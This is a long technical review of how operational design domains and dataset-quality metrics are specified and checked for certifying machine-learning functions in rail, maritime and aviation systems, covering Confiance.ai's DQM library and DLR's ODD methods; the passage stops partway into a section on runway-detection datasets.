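It is hard to assess whether an image dataset is representative because engineers need meaningful variables to compare it with its population, and pixels do not provide them directly. Delseny and colleagues consider some cases more tractable, such as a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms in which every image shows the same part of the body and comes from a carefully calibrated process. Much of the variation comes from known factors such as age and body size, so researchers can sample by those factors. Delseny and colleagues consider a similar approach futile for a camera that identifies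 objects in video, unless the ODD is severely restricted. Evidence against representativeness is easier to find, since a new image unlike anything in the training dataset may reveal a gap.

The workgroup did not agree on which datasets should be representative. One option was to require representativeness only of the test dataset, which provides the evidence of compliance. Delseny and colleagues call this idea "very controversial" within the group. Under this option, developers might discover only at the end that their training dataset was weak, which would be expensive, and the process would lose one level of verification.

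The group's texts also differ on how representative training data must be. Picard and colleagues require representative data for testing, and also for training so that the model captures the expected behaviour. The published standard, by the same seven authors, relaxes the requirement for training data, which must cover the operating conditions as fully as possible but need not do so in strict proportion.

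The published version seems more practical. If a signal appears once in every 1,000 images, a training dataset of 10,000 images in operational proportions would contain about ten examples of it, probably too few to learn from. Including 500 would help the model recognise the signal, but might also make the model report it too often. Testing on a dataset in operational proportions would show the overall effect on the error rate. Broad coverage therefore matters more than exact proportions in training, but both are necessary for estimating operational performance.

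Cappi and colleagues conclude that their recommendations are still incomplete and that representativeness especially needs more investigation. They do not expect data alone to provide enough confidence, so they would also restrict the domain with operating rules where possible and prevent the model from being used on data outside the distribution. For example, a railway could keep the signal reader off lines that the dataset does not cover. Operating rules could not keep glare or a passing bird out of the picture, so the train would still need to detect such images in service.

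## Confiance.ai's method for defining domains and its dataset metrics, 2021–2026

From 2021 to 2024, the French research programme Confiance.ai developed methods and software for using AI in critical industrial systems. The DEEL workgroup had worked through its dataset rules on a railway signal reader, whereas Confiance.ai wanted tools that any industry could use. Its members produced a method for defining an ODD in fields other than driving, as well as DQM (Data Quality Metrics), an open-source library that scores datasets.

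### Members, money and successors

Confiance.ai was the technological part of a *Grand Défi*, a public investment programme that aimed to make AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives a budget of €45 million for 2021–2024. It lists nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research bodies (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX). According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai*, the state chose SystemX to coordinate the programme, and SystemX also contributed research, as the other members did.

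Sources differ on the size of the state's share. At the launch, the transport minister said it was €30 million for Confiance.ai. *AMI programme scientifique confiance.ai* (2021), the programme's call for academic partners, gives the same €30 million as the funding for the whole Grand Défi, which had two other pillars.

Emmanuelle Escorihuela, an Airbus engineer, chaired the steering committee at the launch. She co-wrote *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), which categorizes the data that an aircraft's machine-learned functions can encounter. Juliette Mattioli of Thales was the chair by March 2024.

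The members tried their early tools on six problems listed in an October 2021 press release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021): scene understanding from a camera, weld inspection, forecasting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs, visual checks in factories, and collision avoidance for drones. The first 20 or so tools included methods for building and characterising datasets.

The Confiance.ai programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit founded in Brussels a year later, now maintains its results. These include more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools, according to the association's summary, *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales led the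 preparations for the association. Airbus, Renault, Valeo and Atos, all founding members of Confiance.ai, are not listed among the leaders.

### Using risk to define a domain

Adedjouma, Botella and colleagues (2024), in *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems*, argue that the ODD's origins in the car industry have hindered its use elsewhere, and find that it came with too little guidance on the systems engineering needed to define one. They propose an industry-neutral definition based on established systems frameworks and use risk analysis to apply it. In their view, an ODD must account for technology, the environment, regulation and user expectations. The paper is a result of the programme, and both the programme and SystemX list it on HAL, the French open archive.

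Adedjouma and colleagues demonstrate the method on a maritime case. Ships are a good test of a general definition because much of a car's ODD, such as lane markings and road surfaces, has no equivalent at sea. A ship's ODD instead covers conditions such as wave height, nearby traffic and the depth of water under the keel.

Engineers need a way to decide which conditions to include, because they could keep adding them indefinitely. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that completely defining the operating context could be intractable in a complex, open environment. It also criticises existing approaches for specifying each element in isolation and at inconsistent levels of detail. Risk analysis can help with both problems.

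Suppose an autonomous ferry uses a camera to spot small boats. Its engineers could start from the harm they want to prevent, a collision, and work back to the conditions that might cause one, such as fog, a low sun that dazzles the camera, or waves high enough to hide boats in the troughs. For each condition, they estimate how often the ferry will meet it and how bad the result could be. If fog carries too much risk, they can leave it out of the ODD and keep the ferry in port when visibility is poor, or include it and collect enough foggy images to train and test the model. They can also add radar so that the ferry can sail in fog without relying on the camera. Fog would then be in the ferry's operational domain but outside the camera's ODD.

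Risk can also determine how finely to divide a parameter. If the ferry needs 400 metres to stop, the difference between 300 and 500 metres of visibility matters far more than the difference between 5 and 10 kilometres. The ODD therefore needs narrow visibility bands only near the stopping distance.

This approach still depends on people recognising the hazards first. Sailors would think of fog but might miss something that affects only the model, such as the colour of a boat's hull.

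The MIT thesis *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (2020) had already developed a risk-based ODD framework for cars. An automotive patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, describes defining the ODD from objective risk measures that reflect what the driving system can do. Measuring that risk requires a working system, so the ODD comes after the training data. In the French certification argument, the ODD must come first, although engineers could still revise it later, for example by excluding snow after the model did badly in it. They would then need new test images.

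In 2026, Werner and Christensen proposed a table format for recording the operational domain and the ODD in aviation. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression.

### From the domain to the data

By March 2024, Confiance.ai had combined its tools into what it called an end-to-end method. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) sorts them into nine groups, including end-to-end engineering and data lifecycle management. The programme's definitions of data quality refer to the ODD, which therefore connects the engineering of the system to that of its data. IRT SystemX's *Welcome to dqm-ml's documentation* defines representativeness as how well the distribution of a dataset's key characteristics conforms to a specification such as the ODD, and diversity as the presence of all the information that the specification requires.

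This connection works only if the dataset records each parameter in the ODD. If the ODD limits visibility, for example, someone has to record the visibility for every image. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* finds that ODD definitions for driving are often too ambiguous to check against a dataset. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, finds that automotive safety standards do not adequately address dataset quality, traceability or ODD specification.

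*DQM* (Chaouche, Randon et al., 2024) presents the programme's library for measuring datasets, which SystemX developed with Atos and CEA. The library has three families of metrics that need no model (completeness, representativeness and diversity) and a fourth, domain gap, that uses a model to compare two sets of images. The first three are calculated from a table of recorded values, not from the images, so a foggy image recorded as "clear" counts as clear. EASA has sponsored its own review of dataset metrics.

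### Two meanings of completeness

In DQM, completeness is the share of fields that contain a value, but certification engineers usually use the word for how far a dataset covers the ODD. The library's guide, IRT SystemX's *Guideline*, gives an example with four columns, in which 100%, 78.2%, 48% and 21.1% of the fields contain values. The overall score is their average, 0.61825.

The completeness score depends only on whether fields have values. A dataset filmed entirely on sunny afternoons would score a perfect 1 if every field were filled, even if the ODD included night and snow, and could score much higher than a dataset that covered every condition but lacked some GPS positions. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lists completeness and coverage as separate data quality metrics, according to IoT Insider.

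Missing values still matter because other checks require those values. For example, a completeness score would have shown that FRSign lacks the GPS positions needed for the DEEL check on the sun's elevation. Values can also be missing for reasons connected with the ODD. If a visibility sensor fails in dense fog, the empty fields will belong to the foggiest images, and a histogram of the remaining values will show too little fog.

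### Comparing a dataset with a specified distribution

DQM offers the chi-square test as one measure of representativeness. Engineers divide a parameter into categories, work out how many images the specification implies for each, and calculate

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

where *O* is the actual number of images in a category and *E* the expected number. Suppose an ODD specifies the weather shares below, and a dataset has 1,000 images.

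| Weather | Specified share | Expected images | Actual images | (*O* − *E*)² / *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 600 | 640 | 2.67 |
| Rain | 25% | 250 | 240 | 0.40 |
| Fog | 10% | 100 | 85 | 2.25 |
| Snow | 5% | 50 | 35 | 4.50 |

The total is 9.82, and nearly half of it comes from snow. With four categories, a random sample that followed the specification would produce a total at least this large about 2% of the time. This probability, the p-value, is below the usual 5% threshold, so by that standard the dataset does not match the specification.

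The result depends on the size of the dataset. With the same proportions but only 200 images, χ² is 1.96 and the p-value is 0.58, so the dataset passes. With 10,000 images, χ² is 98 and the dataset fails by a wide margin. The shortage of snow is 30% in every case. Engineers could therefore pass the test by collecting less data, the opposite of what a certification authority wants. It seems better to require a tolerance on each share, like the one in the DEEL check, and enough images that chance has little effect.

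The test also assumes independent images, so counting every frame of a video separately makes ordinary variation between videos look like a serious mismatch.

DQM's documented chi-square test also limits the target distribution, because it compares data only with a uniform or a normal distribution. Neither fits the weather shares in the table, so an engineer would have to write a separate test for them. The user specifies the distribution and the number of bins, but the guide describes no setting for the distribution's mean or range. If DQM estimates these from the dataset, the test checks only the distribution's shape. Temperatures clustered between 2°C and 6°C could then pass the test for a normal distribution, even if the ODD ran from −20°C to 40°C.

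For continuous parameters such as temperature, DQM also has the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the share of the data below each value with the share expected under the target distribution, and reports the largest difference. The documentation again lists only uniform and normal targets.

The programme also developed its own measure, granular and relative theoretical entropy (GRTE). Entropy describes how evenly data are spread over a set of bins. It depends on the share of data in each bin but not on which condition the bin represents. For example, swapping the shares of fog and snow would leave the entropy unchanged, so engineers who use an entropy score should also look at the histogram.

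In the guide's sample results, the two measures give different impressions of how well three columns match a normal distribution. The GRTE scores are 0.84, 0.76 and 0.70, which on their own might suggest a fairly good match. The chi-square scores, which appear to be p-values, are all below 10⁻³³, so the test firmly rejects a normal distribution for every column. The worst-fitting column also differs between the two measures. Neither measure comes with a threshold that a certification engineer could use to judge whether a match is acceptable.

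All these measures also need a target distribution. If an engineer guesses that fog makes up 2% of operation when it makes up 10%, a test dataset with 2% fog will match the specification but misrepresent actual operating conditions.

### Missing combinations

DQM scores representativeness one column at a time, so, like the DEEL check, it can miss absent combinations. Suppose an ODD specifies that 30% of images should show night and 20% should show rain, with rain equally likely by day and by night. A dataset of 1,000 images should then include 60 that show rain at night. If it instead has 500 dry images and 200 rainy ones by day, and 300 dry images but no rainy ones by night, it still has exactly the right numbers of night images and rainy images. Testing each parameter separately therefore gives a χ² of zero, a perfect match.

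If the engineer tests the four combinations together, χ² is about 107 and the gap is obvious. But the DEEL workgroup's 15 variables for railway signals have millions of combinations, so most would be empty in any realistic dataset. Testing every pair of variables is more practical, since there are only 105 pairs, but it can miss a gap that involves three variables, such as rain at night in a station.

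More tests also produce more false alarms. If an engineer tests 15 independent parameters at the 5% threshold, a good dataset has a 54% chance of failing at least one test. With 105 pairs, at least one failure is almost certain unless the engineer uses a stricter threshold.

Engineers therefore have to decide which combinations matter, and the risk analysis used to define the ODD could help. Rain at night should have its own target if wet surfaces reflect lamps and cause the model to make errors. The target also has to allow for dependencies between parameters. Snow is impossible at some temperatures, for example, so multiplying the separate shares would give the wrong expected number.

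### Measuring diversity

Although the programme defines diversity as the presence of everything that the specification requires, some of DQM's diversity metrics measure something else. The Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat, is

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the data in category *i*. It is the probability that two images drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different categories. For four types of weather, it ranges from 0, when all the images show the same weather, to 0.75, when the four types are equally common.

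The dataset in the table above scores 0.524. A dataset with 600 clear images, 250 rainy, 150 foggy and none with snow scores 0.555. The second dataset scores higher despite lacking a required condition because its images are spread more evenly over the remaining types. Counting the empty categories would reveal the missing snow. The programme also developed a metric called relative diversity for the library.

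### Measuring the gap between two datasets

Domain gap metrics compare two sets of images without a table of recorded values. An engineer might use them to check whether synthetic images resemble real ones, or whether a new camera produces images like those in the training dataset. DQM first passes each image through a neural network already trained for another purpose and extracts the network's internal description of the image, a list of numbers called features. The guide's example uses ResNet-18, a small network.

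One of the library's metrics is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a function *k* that gives a high value for similar features and a low value for different ones. For images *x* and *x′* from dataset A, and *y* and *y′* from dataset B,

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If the average similarity is 0.8 within dataset A, 0.7 within dataset B and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If both datasets come from the same distribution, images are as similar between the datasets as within them, so MMD² is close to zero.

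MMD is good at finding differences that affect every image, such as a change of camera. It is much worse at finding a rare condition that one dataset lacks. Suppose dataset A has no fog, and dataset B is the same except that foggy images make up 1% of it. The MMD between A and B is then only 1% of the MMD between A and a set of purely foggy images, and MMD² is one ten-thousandth as large. With a few thousand images, sampling noise could easily hide such a small difference.

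Among DQM's other gap metrics, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that one set of features would have to move to match the other. H-divergence depends on how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart. The results of all these metrics depend on the network that produces the features. A signal lamp occupies few pixels, so a network trained on other images might give almost the same features for a red signal and a yellow one. The gap between two datasets can also be zero when neither covers the ODD, for example if the ODD includes snow and both datasets lack it.

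### Industrial use and version 2

Chaouche and colleagues report that Confiance.ai used DQM to evaluate industrial datasets, including some for autonomous driving. IRT SystemX's *DQM* (2025) reports that Naval Group and Valeo have integrated the library into their methods. It quotes Faouzi Adjed, one of the library's developers, who believes experiments have shown that the library is effective, but it gives no measurements. It would be more useful to compare the DQM scores of several datasets with the error rates, preferably measured in service, of models trained on them.

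The programme did publish a figure for another method. Air Liquide counts gas bottles with cameras, and the counts were less reliable at night and in rain or snow. Engineers used generative AI to turn night into day and remove droplets and snowflakes before the model received the picture, rather than retraining the model on such images. In effect, this brought difficult inputs back to conditions the model already handled. SystemX reports fewer errors at night and precision above 98%, but does not give the earlier precision. The method may be good enough for counting stock, but in a safety-critical system the transformation would also need certification, since it could erase an object or invent one.

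The association is now converting the library to version 2. The 2026 release candidate, described in the European Trustworthy AI Association's *DQM-ML*, can process datasets too large for a computer's memory and lets users add their own metrics. It keeps the completeness and representativeness metrics and most of the gap metrics, and adds measures of visual quality. The diversity metrics, which the programme defined as checking for everything the ODD requires, are still only in version 1. The developers plan to add the missing metrics before the final release.

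## Data categories inside and outside an aircraft's operating domain, 2023–2026

The DEEL and Confiance.ai checks compare a dataset with a written ODD, so they cannot reveal mistakes in the ODD itself. A 2023 paper that grew out of the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee on AI classifies the data that a learned function can encounter in flight, including data that reveal such mistakes. Escorihuela of Airbus wrote it with Fateh Kaakai of Thales, Sridhar Adibhatla of Rockdale Systems and Ganesh Pai of KBR and NASA's Ames Research Center. They intend the categories as reference terms for the ML standard that the committee is drafting.

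### Domains within domains

An aircraft's operational domain includes its flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) at which it must operate properly. Kaakai and colleagues pass part of this domain down with the requirements, so the subsystem, the ML constituent inside it and each model inside the constituent all have their own operational design domains (ODDs).

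The model's ODD may be the same as the constituent's, but it is often smaller. Engineers can also make it larger than the operational domain so that the model behaves robustly near the limits. If an input lies inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's, the model must not process it. The constituent still has to handle it, for instance by passing it to conventional software.

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an ODD into three groups:

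- **Environmental parameters** describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind, ice and dust. For a camera, they also include brightness, contrast and blur.
- **Operational parameters** describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude, Mach number and pitch angle.
- **System health parameters** specify whether the function must still work after gradual wear, a sensor failure or damage to a control surface.

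The groups are more useful as a checklist than as a strict classification. Blur, for instance, counts as environmental but can come from a badly focused lens on the aircraft. System health is probably the easiest group to neglect when collecting data, because most recordings come from aircraft in good condition.

### The take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the levels with a learned function for take-off. The constituent's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The lower altitude limit is negative because some airports lie below sea level. The developers have too few recordings of take-offs from these airports, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The table shows how points fall into the categories for the model's ODD.

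| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner that the function must cover | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | At a corner that the function need not cover | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
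| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same point, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if the engineers had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The same point can belong to different categories at the model and constituent levels. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose ODD continues below sea level. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a corner case for the constituent and an outlier for the model. Testers examining behaviour at the limits therefore need a separate list of cases for each level.

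The printed definitions of edge and corner cases overlap. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, while a corner case has "at least one", so a point with one parameter at its limit would be both. Yet Kaakai and colleagues state that the categories do not overlap within a given ODD. They later describe infeasible corner cases as having two or more parameters at their limits, and every corner case in their example has two, so they probably meant "two or more" in the definition as well.

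The take-off domain is a pentagon, apparently because a sloping side cuts off the infeasible corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet. At each end of that side, only one parameter is at its limit. These ends are edge cases if engineers count the parameters at their limits, but corner cases if they follow the part of the definition that puts feasible corner cases at the vertices. Points between these ends have neither parameter at its overall limit, so they fit neither category. They are still worth testing, because the training data lie on only one side of them.

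Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers did not intend the function for cargo aircraft, these take-offs are outliers. If they did, they missed a requirement, and the ODD should extend to Mach 0.5. The recorded speeds are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the function's intended purpose.

The inlier in the table comes from a scaling error that turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet. A range check would reject the original altitude but accept the wrong one. If the error is in the training data, the model learns to respond at 2,000 feet in a way that is appropriate at 20,000, the consequence Kaakai and colleagues describe. If it happens in service, the model responds to an aircraft at 20,000 feet as if it were at 2,000. A second, independent altitude source could expose the error.

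### When a parameter is missing

The take-off ODD omits air temperature. Hot air is thinner and carries sound faster, so the same altitude and Mach number can correspond to a different take-off on a hot day. In the example, Kaakai and colleagues have the model respond to Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet as if it were Mach 0.225. Both values are well inside the written ODD, so range checks do not detect the problem.

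The numbers illustrate the idea, but the effect they show is too large. At a fixed airspeed, the Mach number is inversely proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature. For temperature alone to lower the Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225, the air would have to warm from a typical −13°C at that altitude to about 190°C. A rise of 30°C would lower the Mach number only to about 0.284.

A missing parameter can also cause the opposite mistake, where engineers treat valid data as outliers. An ODD that included take-off weight, for example, could allow Mach 0.45 for heavy aircraft only.

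Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitors may be unable to detect novelty data, reasoning that if engineers could detect the missing condition in service, they would already have included it in the ODD. That is too pessimistic in this example, because aircraft routinely measure the outside air temperature and the engineers just did not realise that it mattered.

Engineers also use the categories in the safety analysis. They combine each category with a second distinction, between in-sample data, which they used in development, and out-of-sample data, which the model receives only in service. (In-sample data here include the test dataset, which statisticians would usually call out-of-sample.) For each combination, they consider what could go wrong and what requirements or safeguards would help. One resulting requirement is to keep novelty data out of the training dataset. Developers cannot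 verify this directly, since they would need to know the missing parameter to recognise the data. They can only search for missing parameters as thoroughly as possible, as Kaakai and colleagues recommend.

### From two numbers to an image

These categories are easier to apply to an envelope defined by two numbers than to camera images. Mach number and altitude are both inputs to the model and parameters of its ODD, so those two values are enough to locate an input in the ODD. For an image, someone has to record conditions such as rain and viewing angle separately or estimate them from the pixels.

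Edge and corner cases are still useful for planning data collection. A team could film in the poorest visibility that the ODD allows, or from the steepest permitted approach. But the number of corners doubles with each parameter. DEEL's table for railway signals has 15 parameters, which would give 32,768 corners if each had a lower and an upper limit.

Novelty is a much bigger problem for images than for take-off data. The physics of flight limits the factors, such as temperature, that can affect a take-off, but almost anything visible could affect an image model, such as fresh paint, a flooded field or a new crane beside the runway. Being well inside the ODD is also less reassuring for an image. A take-off between two familiar speeds and altitudes is usually much like both of them, but two images with the same recorded weather and viewing angle can look very different.

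The categories therefore give engineers a good vocabulary for reviewing an image dataset, but to sort the images, engineers would first need parameters they can measure in the image itself.

### The work left undone

By 2023, engineers were applying the method to airborne collision avoidance, safe flight termination and the spacing of aircraft on approach. Kaakai and colleagues report no results from these trials. They expect validation to come largely from agreement in the committee and eventual endorsement by regulators. That would show that experts find the categories reasonable, but not that using them prevents failures.

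The paper left the main practical tasks to a promised follow-up. Aviation had no rigorous process for developing and validating a constituent's ODD, or for verifying that data cover it. The paper also called for a formal treatment of the categories, partly to check whether they cover an entire ODD. Formal definitions would probably have exposed the overlap between edge and corner cases. The analysis mainly considered one model in one constituent, so it did not address hazards that arise when several models interact.

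### A domain written by experts

In February 2026, Werner and Christensen of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed a process for writing an ODD. Engineers first write down the system's intended use, users and operating scenarios. They then specify the operational domain, divide the system into functions and identify the ones that use ML. From these they derive an ODD for each ML constituent, which helps them choose the model's inputs.

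The framework records each domain as a table, with a row for each condition and a column that marks it as included or excluded. The constituent's table has extra columns for each parameter's distribution and source sensor. Subject-matter experts then check that the table is correct and complete, with no relevant condition missing.

Werner and Christensen tried the framework on PYCASX, a research system based on the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. PYCASX has one constituent for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones. The operational domain covers flight between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather. For the vertical constituent, the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters more than either aircraft's own altitude, so the engineers used that difference as the parameter instead.

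The new limit in the table, 10,000 feet, comes from the domain above. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the constituent considers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft moving towards each other at that rate would close a gap of 10,000 feet in this time. A reviewer can repeat the calculation and would know to change the limit if the permitted climb rate changed.

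Other entries fit a simulation better than a real aircraft. The table gives the pilot's reaction time as 0 seconds and assumes no GPS error. Read literally, it places every flight with a human pilot outside the ODD. The framework also assumes that any condition missing from the table has no effect on the system. Developers have to validate this assumption, and if it were wrong, they would encounter novelty data.

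The table format cannot make one parameter's range depend on another's, a limitation Werner and Christensen acknowledge. This would matter even for the take-off example, because separate ranges for Mach number and altitude describe a rectangle, which would again include the infeasible corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet.

Werner and Christensen judge that their framework fully meets eight of the 11 requirements they drew from EASA's objectives and partly meets the other three. The requirement for ODD parameters is among those partly met, because the tables give distributions only for parameters with a single fixed value. Distributions for the other parameters would have to wait until the developers had collected the data. Werner and Christensen criticise an earlier ODD for ACAS Xu, by the MLEAP research consortium, partly because it has no distributions, but their own has none for any parameter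 that varies.

The DLR ODD is more informative than MLEAP's in other respects. MLEAP's ODD consists of six numerical ranges, which would admit encounters with helicopters. The DLR table for the horizontal constituent has 18 rows, which limit the function to aeroplanes and specify how quickly the pilot's own aircraft must be able to turn.

### A domain inferred from recordings

Three weeks earlier, members of the same DLR group had posted a preprint that takes the opposite approach. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) infer the ODD from recorded operating conditions. They argue that experts can often give each parameter's range but find it almost impossible to define in advance how parameters depend on each other, especially when weather is involved.

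In their method, each recorded condition *x*ᵢ becomes an anchor. An affinity function αᵢ(*x*) has the value 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 as a new condition *x* gets further away. The overall affinity combines all the anchors:

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

If *x* has an affinity of 0.6 with one anchor, 0.5 with another and almost none with the rest, the overall affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if this value reaches a chosen threshold.

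The distances between recordings determine how quickly each affinity falls. Anchors in densely recorded areas have a wide influence, which fills the gaps between them, while an isolated anchor covers only conditions very close to it. If developers know that a condition should be outside the domain, the program narrows the influence of nearby anchors until the affinity there is low enough.

In the revised version of the preprint, the developers also hold back some recordings to set the threshold, for example so that a new condition from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD. This limits how often the ODD rejects ordinary conditions, but not how often it accepts unsuitable ones. A system that switched off in one of every ten ordinary encounters would also be of limited use.

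A simpler method would draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recordings, but this shape can include conditions that nobody recorded. In a test, Christensen and colleagues excluded encounters with less than about 300 feet of vertical separation and no more than eight seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from this region, compared with 4.2% for the affinity method. When the researchers supplied other points from the region as known exclusions, the error fell to 0.55%.

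Christensen and colleagues also tested the method on collision-avoidance systems with known ODDs, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Over 99% of the test points that the inferred ODDs accepted were inside the known ODDs. But as the threshold varied from the 10% setting to almost zero, the inferred ODDs accepted only 59–63% of the vertical test points inside the known ODD, and 46–66% of the horizontal ones. The researchers explain that the recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODDs.

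The gap may be larger than it appears from these figures. The researchers created half of the test points by slightly altering recorded states and spread the other half evenly over somewhat enlarged parameter ranges. Even at the lowest threshold, correctly accepted points made up about 50% of all vertical test points and 48% of horizontal ones. If most of these were altered recordings, the inferred ODDs accepted very little of the remaining space.

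An unvisited part of the known ODD may be physically impossible or just missing from the recordings, and the method cannot distinguish between these cases. It also cannot determine whether a recorded condition is safe, so a dangerous one stays inside the ODD unless someone labels it as an exclusion. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and present the inferred ODD as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument.

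The method still depends on people to choose the parameters. If the recordings contain only Mach number and altitude, hot and cold take-offs with the same values appear as the same point. The January version of the preprint defines two ODDs as equal if they generate the same data. Under that definition, an ODD with a temperature limit could be equal to one without it if temperature is not recorded.

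People also have to define what makes two conditions similar. For the horizontal system, the program calculates the difference between headings of −179° and 179° as 358°, although they are only 2° apart. An engineer who knew the numbers were headings would measure the difference around the circle.

### Tracing data to scenarios

Rabe's 2026 doctoral plan addresses the formal link between an ODD and its data, mainly for cars but also for unmanned aircraft. It represents the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the possible motion of the vehicle, the motion of other road users or aircraft, and environmental conditions such as a minimum light level of 500 lux. Logical constraints remove impossible or irrelevant combinations that separate ranges for each parameter cannot exclude.

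A support function then assigns to each scenario the data items that show it. Several properties of a dataset can be defined from this assignment. Completeness, in the sense of covering the ODD, means that every scenario has some data. Sufficiency requires a minimum number of items for each scenario. A third property is whether the distribution of the data represents the ODD without bias.

These properties would make some of the decisions in the take-off example easier to review. Developers could define take-offs from below sea level as a scenario and set a minimum number of recordings for it. If there were too few, they could collect more or remove the scenario from the model's ODD, and the record would show why. Tracing recordings back to scenarios would help with the cargo aircraft. A take-off at Mach 0.45 would match no scenario, so someone would have to decide whether to discard the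 recording or correct the ODD.

The approach depends on how finely engineers divide the scenarios, and its benefits are unproven. Rabe's abstract describes substantially reducing dataset size while preserving performance, but the plan lists the experiments on public driving datasets among the next steps.

### Comparing the two approaches

The best argument for having experts write the operational design domain (ODD) is that they can do so before the dataset exists, which lets engineers discover whether the data fall short of it. If engineers infer the ODD from a dataset, that dataset covers it almost by construction, so checking coverage proves little. Experts can also include a rare condition that nobody has recorded and exclude a common one that is unsafe. This approach suits collision avoidance particularly well because existing standards already define many of the operating conditions.

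Inferring the ODD from data makes most sense for an existing operation with many recordings and complicated dependencies between parameters. An expert might define the range of operating conditions as a rectangle when it is really a pentagon, or overlook the speed of cargo aircraft. Recordings of enough flights would reveal both mistakes. It is less clear that a regulator would accept an ODD inferred this way as the specification. Werner and Christensen could not tell from EASA's guidance whether developers may build an ODD from collected data, so they derived theirs from the requirements.

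For certification, it seems better to treat the expert-written ODD as the specification and use an inferred ODD to challenge it. Recorded conditions outside the written ODD may indicate a missing requirement or improper use of the system. Conditions in the written ODD that have no recordings near them may indicate missing data or an impossible combination. An expert has to determine the cause in each case.

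This comparison would still miss any parameter that is absent from both the written ODD and the recordings. To find such a parameter, engineers would have to record more than the ODD requires and check whether the model's errors vary with the extra measurements. In the take-off example, they could log the air temperature on every test flight and see whether the model does worse on hot days.

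## From landing geometry to images in a runway-detection dataset, 2023–2026

In a 2024 paper, Cappi and colleagues, from SNCF, Airbus, DGA, IRT Saint Exupéry and ONERA, took on the harder case of a landing system that uses a camera. They translated the geometry of a landing into requirements for images and checked the LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) dataset against them. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues had introduced LARD in 2023.

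Airliners can already land automatically. But the equipment is expensive and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, so crews use it only in bad weather, according to Ducoffe and colleagues. In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway. A camera system could take over some of that work if airlines ever fly with a single pilot.

### A landing in six numbers

Pilots aim for a pair of markings 300 metres beyond the landing threshold, the line where the runway starts. Cappi and colleagues use three parameters for the aircraft's position relative to this aiming point and three for its attitude. They call the permitted ranges of these six parameters the generic landing approach cone.

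| Parameter | Range | Main effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Size of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | Apparent length of the runway |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Slant of the runway |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° | Shift to the left or right |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Shift up or down |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Tilt |

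Most airliners fly the approach with the nose slightly up, so the pitch range fits a downward-pointing camera better than it fits the aircraft. This matters if engineers later compare the cone with recorded flights.

### Narrowing the task

The learned part of the system has to estimate the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway. Cappi and colleagues divide this task into three stages, following a design by the company Daedalean. First, a learned detector, the only part the paper covers, draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that box. The second stage finds the runway's four corners in the cropped image. The third calculates the aircraft's position from the corners with conventional geometry.

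At first the ODD only required the aircraft to be inside the cone. The researchers then added three restrictions to make detection easier:

- The runway must have a "piano", the row of painted stripes just beyond the threshold.
- The aircraft may be inside the approach cone of only one runway, although others may be visible.
- The whole runway must be visible.

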